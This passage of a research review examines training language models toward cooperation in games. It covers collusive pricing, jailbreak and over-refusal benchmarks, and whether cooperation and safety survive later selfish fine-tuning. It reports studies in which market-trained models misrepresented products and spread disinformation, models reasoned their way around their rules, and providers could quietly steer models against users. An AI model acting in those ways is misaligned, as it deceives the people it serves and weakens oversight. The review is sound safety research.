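| Two Kantian agents, profit-protecting prompt | 1.64 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Two self-interested agents, same prompt | 1.73 | 62.2 | 48.6 |
| Two untrained agents, same prompt | 1.84 | 66.4 | 39.3 |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 67.5 | 32.7 |

Compared with the competitive equilibrium, the untrained pair gained about 22 and cost their customers about 32.

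Most of the rewards researchers use to teach cooperation would encourage collusion if the training game were a pricing game. A utilitarian reward, based on the sum of the two sellers' profits, is highest at the monopoly price. A rule against defecting on a cooperator becomes a rule against undercutting a seller that has kept its price high. A tit-for-tat seller responds to a price cut with its own price cut, and the threat of that response keeps the members of a tacit cartel from lowering their prices.

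*Homo moralis* preferences have the same problem. A seller with these preferences gives weight to what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. If two such sellers weighted this profit and their ordinary self-interest equally, the weighting that Lu and colleagues trained for, they would settle at a price of about 1.71 in a single round, compared with 1.47 for two selfish sellers.

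The Kantian agents did the opposite and charged less than the self-interested ones. Lu and colleagues describe the agents' below-competitive price as consistent with favouring outcomes that everyone could adopt. That explanation holds only if "everyone" includes the customers, who are not players in the formula. The model may have learned a looser idea of morality from the word "moral" in its training examples, which would be a real shift in values, though not the intended one. The agents may also have settled on a low price early and stayed there. Three runs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

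Cooperation can also help outsiders. If the competing web crawlers that knocked code-hosting sites offline had held back, the sites, which were not players either, would have stayed online. A payoff table alone doesn't show whether cooperation helps or harms outsiders, so training an agent to raise the players' total doesn't teach it to treat a cartel differently from a shared effort to keep a website running.

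A designer can make the reward account for the outsiders' losses. In the pricing game, the sum of profit and customer surplus is highest when the price equals the cost of 1, and the sellers then earn nothing. No company would want an agent that sets that price, so a rule against coordinating prices with competitors is more practical. Training could also include games in which the players' agreement harms someone else, so that agreeing is not always the right move.

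### Did the safety scores really improve?

Lu and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned GPT-4o on standard safety benchmarks. The largest change was on StrongREJECT, which uses jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to produce content it should refuse. On a sample of 100 prompts, the score for resisting the most effective jailbreaks rose from 0.22 to 0.84. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests with alarming words, the share the model answered fully rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Factual accuracy hardly changed, at about 0.37.

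The fine-tuned model also scored 0.97 on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. The right answer to these questions is that there isn't enough information. Of the model's wrong answers, 57% went against the stereotype, but this is weak evidence of reduced bias because the model got only about 3% of these questions wrong.

The jailbreak result is surprisingly large given that the model was fine-tuned on 400 worked payoff calculations, none of which involved refusing anything. Fine-tuning may have made the model worse at following the convoluted instructions in jailbreaks, and the automated grader may have counted its confused answers as harmless. The XSTest result doesn't rule this out, because XSTest's questions are plainly worded.

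Lu and colleagues do not say whether they tested the self-interested agent or the Kantian one. If both agents' safety improved equally, the cause would be something the two trainings share, not a cooperative value. Lu and colleagues presented the safety gains as a main result in their January 2026 abstract but left them out of the February version.

### Rewarding the user's welfare directly

Zhu and colleagues first tried an indirect approach, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on three classic games: a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining game with alternating offers, and a signalling game, where one player has to infer what the other knows from its actions. Rewards fluctuated widely and training did not converge. Piche and colleagues got stable cooperation from a Qwen model of the same size in most of their runs, so the instability may come from the training method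 or the choice of games.

They then tested the model on six sets of mathematics problems. The largest gain was from 33.1% to 40.5%, on a set with few problems, and the score on another set fell from 33.6% to 29.2%. No change was larger than about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain all of them. Mathematics problems also test ability, so a model could become much more eager to please without its scores changing.

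Zhu and colleagues therefore turned to assistant tasks and treated the conversation as a game. In their example, a vague question with a quick answer is worth 1 each to the user and the model, while a detailed question with a fuller answer is worth 3 to each. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, but if 3 is the most that either side can get, as they suggest, neither would gain by departing from the better outcome, and the game is closer to a stag hunt. The model then has to reassure the user that a detailed question is worth the effort, which it can do by asking for clarification.

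They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, writing, safety and ambiguous factual questions. The table compares rewards by how often the model offered a safe alternative to a harmful request, gave a helpful answer to a harmless one, and asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

| Reward | Harmful request | Harmless request | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
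| No training | 9.9% | 18.9% | 4.0% |
| User welfare only | 63.8% | 99.3% | 90.7% |
| Model welfare only | 96.7% | 95.3% | 92.7% |
| Equal-weight sum of both | 91.5% | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Geometric mean of both | 98.0% | 96.6% | 94.0% |

A plain refusal without an alternative counted as a failure, so the untrained model's 9.9% doesn't mean that it complied with the other harmful requests. The model trained only on user welfare was the most helpful with harmless requests but the weakest of the trained models with harmful ones. This looks like over-compliance, which would suggest that serving the user alone can reduce safety, but a simpler explanation is that the user-welfare score also rewards brevity, and a refusal with a useful alternative takes more words.

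Three human raters also preferred the model trained on the geometric mean, giving it 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained on example answers and 3.46 for the untrained one. They did not rate the models trained on the other rewards, so their scores don't show that people prefer joint welfare to user welfare.

The company running the model can also steer it by editing the payoff table that the model writes before answering. When Zhu and colleagues edited the table during generation to reflect a change from a flat subscription to paying per token, the model switched from asking a clarifying question to answering directly. They acknowledge that a provider could use this to manipulate users. A model that "cooperates" with its user may therefore also be weighing the provider's commercial interests, and the user can't see how heavily.

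### Training on written moral dilemmas

*MoralReason* also uses no games. It uses two-option dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the option each moral theory would favour. After the researchers removed the dilemmas on which all the theories agreed, 171 remained. They trained Qwen3-4B on 119 of these and tested it on 50 others. The model earned 3 points for choosing the option its theory favoured, and lost 1 for the other option and 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory.

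The utilitarian model's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on the held-out dilemmas, a larger gain than the deontological model's. Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586. The scoring formula can magnify small differences between the theories, and the scores are not the share of dilemmas in which a model followed its theory. The published figures imply that the deontological model chose options favoured by its own theory at most about 22 percentage points more often than it chose utilitarian options.

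The researchers also reported the best score each model reached on the held-out dilemmas during training, which makes the results look better than they would on new dilemmas. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

*MoralReason* criticises earlier game experiments because their test scenarios resembled the training ones. Its own test has the same weakness, since the held-out dilemmas come from the same collection as the training ones and use the same two-option format. The result shows transfer between written dilemmas, not from a game to assistant work. A developer also might not want a moral theory to transfer completely, because in one dilemma the option labelled utilitarian is to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again.

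### No direct test of helpfulness or sycophancy

No published study appears to measure helpfulness, over-compliance or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) before and after prosocial game training. The closest benchmarks are StrongREJECT and XSTest, which measure whether a model refuses too little or too much. Neither tests whether a model gives in when a user insists that a wrong answer is right, or accepts an unreasonable demand to avoid conflict.

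Different kinds of cooperative training could have different side effects. An unconditional cooperator might become an assistant that agrees too easily. An agent trained on the sum of both sides' payoffs might give away its user's money in a negotiation because the other side values it more. A reciprocal agent could avoid both problems but become less helpful to a user who has been rude, which would be a fault in an assistant even though withdrawing cooperation is sensible in a repeated game.

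Researchers could test these predictions by training one copy of a model on a summed reward, one with a reciprocal method, one on its own payoff alone, and a control copy on an unrelated task of the same length. They could give all four the same conversations, including some where a user insists on a false claim and some where the model negotiates for the user. If the payoff-only copy changed as much as the cooperative ones, the cause would be training on games rather than the cooperation it taught.

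## Does trained cooperation survive later training for self-interest?

Developers often keep training a model after it has learned to behave well. A company with a cooperative negotiating agent might train it further on the prices it obtains, a reward that reflects only the company's interests. To test durability directly, researchers would train a model to cooperate, train it again on its own score, and record how fast cooperation falls. They would then bring back the cooperative reward to see whether cooperation returns.

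No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained language models to cooperate and then trained them for self-interest, in games or in simulated markets. The nearest experiments reverse the order, use much smaller networks, or test whether later training weakens something other than cooperation.

### Selfish training first, moral training second

Tennant and colleagues trained in the reverse order. They rewarded their two-billion-parameter model for its own score for 500 episodes, then used either the rule penalty or the sum of both players' points for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning a change in the agent's priorities, not the removal of knowledge from the model.

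Cooperation only partly recovered during the second stage, both against tit-for-tat and against a second learning model. The researchers attribute this to the stage being half as long as their ordinary moral training. In later tests against a random opponent, the retrained agents played much like agents trained only on a moral reward. The switch to the summed reward was less stable than the switch to the rule.

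The selfish stage also affected how agents responded to a test prompt that gave the other agent's last move but no payoffs. Agents trained on the rule alone were more likely than chance to respond to cooperation with cooperation. Agents trained first on their own score and then on the rule were, like the purely selfish agents, more likely than chance to respond to defection with defection.

These results show that a few hundred episodes of training can largely overwrite a strategy learned in the same way. They give no evidence that a moral strategy would be harder to overwrite than a selfish one. In this set-up, the own-score reward favoured defection even against tit-for-tat, so a second stage of training on that reward would probably have removed much of the cooperation.

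### Small networks trained in both orders

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests both orders of training, but on small networks that learn a rule of conduct, not a game strategy. The networks first learned the rule from humans and then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. When this second stage used only sandbox data, the networks broke the rule more than 99% of the time within five exposures to each situation, at every learning rate tested.

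Replay, which mixes earlier training data into later training, prevented this. With full replay, one type of network broke the rule at most 0.01% of the time, both before and after the sandbox.

In the opposite order, networks with full replay spent 2,000 generations in the sandbox and then 20,000 learning from humans. They still broke the rule about 10% of the time. The sandbox made up about 9% of their training, so these violations may just reflect its share of the replayed data.

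### Training models to win customers and votes

Success in a market is a more realistic selfish reward. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

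The table shows the percentage of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as harmful before and after the first kind of training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
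| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 7.78 | 6.64 |

Harmful output rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, but that is only from about 9 pitches to about 15 if the rate covers all 1,024 test products. Qwen won hardly any more customers after this training, so commercial success can't explain much of the change.

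Neither model had been trained to cooperate in games, so the experiment tests only the honesty that comes with ordinary post-training. The simulated customers also judged the pitch alone and had no way to retaliate if they felt cheated, for example by refusing to buy next time. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

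*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Fine-tuning towards business goals raised the deception rate only from 21% to between 23% and 25%, and 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no clear change. But the test was imprecise and could have missed a moderate rise in deception after business training. Fine-tuning towards honesty, for example, lowered the rate by 3 or 4 percentage points, with intervals from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of 12 or 14.

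### How easily does later training remove safety behaviour?

Research on safety training suggests that fine-tuned behaviour can be fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies that found fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Cooperation may be similarly fragile, since ordinary post-training lowers it on average in the small open models that Liu and colleagues tested.

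How well a behaviour survives later training seems to depend on when the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust. The cooperative game agents learned to cooperate through fine-tuning, so their cooperation is the kind that is easily erased.

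In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models that had learned values from the start of pretraining kept their lead on tests of those values after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, but they had no clear advantage in resisting jailbreaks. Across all the models, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When 3,000 safety examples were mixed into the chemistry training, the rate was about 2%.

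Replay may work less well when the new reward directly opposes the old behaviour, as a selfish reward can. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking some of them. The model learned the rewarded misbehaviour. The earlier training slowed this learning in one of two settings, and continuing to reward rule-following on other prompts slowed it further but did not stop it. Learning slowed about as much in a model whose earlier training had left out the relevant rule, so the delay did not come from the rule itself.

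The trained models also often reasoned that their rules did not cover the current case. A cooperative agent later trained for self-interest might similarly decide, for example, that a partner doesn't count as a cooperator.

Some traits last longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model at OpenAI for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a health benchmark fell by 0.31, and a comparison model's fell by 0.35. But on a general test of misalignment, it lost only 0.08, while the comparison model lost 0.36. The comparison model had not had this reinforcement learning, so the researchers can't tell whether the beneficial rewards or the extra training made the difference.

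Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar pattern in small maze-running agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of one shape and colour, then retrained it to reach a different one. When later given a choice between two objects, the agents still favoured features of the first goal, even those the second goal didn't share.

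In both experiments, the second stage of training changed the behaviour it rewarded, and older tendencies survived mainly in situations that stage didn't cover. If cooperation follows the same pattern, selfish training in a game could remove cooperation in that game but leave much of the model's behaviour elsewhere intact.

Lost behaviour may not fully return either. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), harmless fine-tuning only partly repaired a model that harmful fine-tuning had damaged. In the example shown, its misalignment score fell from 95 to 55.

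### Why the training partner should matter

Whether a selfish reward discourages cooperation depends on how the partner plays. Over ten rounds of the running prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing tit-for-tat earns 30 points by always cooperating and 13 by always defecting. Against an unconditional cooperator, always cooperating still earns 30, but always defecting earns 40. Later selfish training should therefore erode cooperation least when the agent's partners reciprocate. This prediction follows from the payoffs, but nobody appears to have tested it on language models that had already learned to cooperate.

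Two experiments support it, both with learners that had no such training. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish learner against a frozen reciprocal agent, and the learner ended up cooperating. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, small networks played against an ordinary selfish learner, which easily exploited a purely cooperative network. A network that could switch between cooperating and defecting was using its cooperative policy almost all the time by the end of training, and the players' total reward approached the maximum.

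The prediction requires a reward that counts future rounds, and the reward Tennant and colleagues used apparently did not. With a discount factor of 0.9, it also requires the partner to be at least 37 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after the agent defects.

A mixture of partners makes cooperation less secure. Suppose the agent defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and watches whether its partner retaliates. Against tit-for-tat, it then returns to cooperation and ends with 28 points, 2 fewer than if it had cooperated throughout. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects from the third round on and ends with 39, a gain of 9. Probing therefore raises the agent's average score if fewer than 9/11 of its partners (about 82%) reciprocate. Selfish training could preserve cooperation with reciprocators while teaching the agent to exploit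 unconditional cooperators.

Self-play may also weaken an agent's tendency to retaliate. Two copies of a reciprocal agent that always cooperate with each other never need to retaliate, so their training gives them no practice in it. If the tendency fades, the copies become unconditional cooperators, and defecting starts to earn more reward than cooperating.

### An experiment that would test the prediction

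Researchers could take three copies of one open model and train the first on the sum of both players' points, train the second to reciprocate, and give the third no game training. They would then retrain each copy on its own score against a frozen tit-for-tat player, a frozen unconditional cooperator and a copy of itself, recording cooperation after every update. Since reciprocal training sometimes ends in greedy play, each pairing of model and opponent would need at least eight runs.

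The untrained copy is essential because a selfish learner can learn to cooperate when its partner reciprocates. If all three copies end up cooperating with tit-for-tat, the earlier training may have contributed nothing. Its effect would show in how far and how quickly cooperation falls in the copies trained to cooperate, relative to the level the untrained copy reaches.

The starting rates of cooperation also need to match, because an agent that almost never defects has few chances to learn that defecting earns more reward. In the simplest policy-gradient learner, which has one probability of cooperating, *p*, and a fixed gain from defecting, each update changes the log-odds of cooperating in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). Falling from 99% cooperation to 50% takes about eight times as many updates as falling from 90% to 50%, and falling from 99.9% takes about 76 times as many. An unconditional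 cooperator could therefore look durable only because it rarely tried defecting.

Two further controls would help identify the cause of any decline in cooperation. The first is to repeat the training with a reward that counts only the current round, in which case a reciprocal partner should do little to preserve cooperation. The second is to fine-tune the cooperative copies on unrelated text for the same number of steps, to measure how much cooperation declines without any selfish reward.

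If cooperation fell as fast against tit-for-tat as against the unconditional cooperator, even when the reward counted every round, the prediction would be wrong. If the prediction held, the researchers could move the agents to a single-round game, where cooperating never increases an agent's own reward. An agent that had kept cooperating only because its partners reciprocated should defect there, while one with a lasting cooperative disposition should still cooperate more often than the untrained copy.

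Finally, they could restore the original cooperative reward and count the updates each agent needs to regain its earlier rate of cooperation. If an agent needs fewer updates than it did the first time, that would suggest selfish training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.
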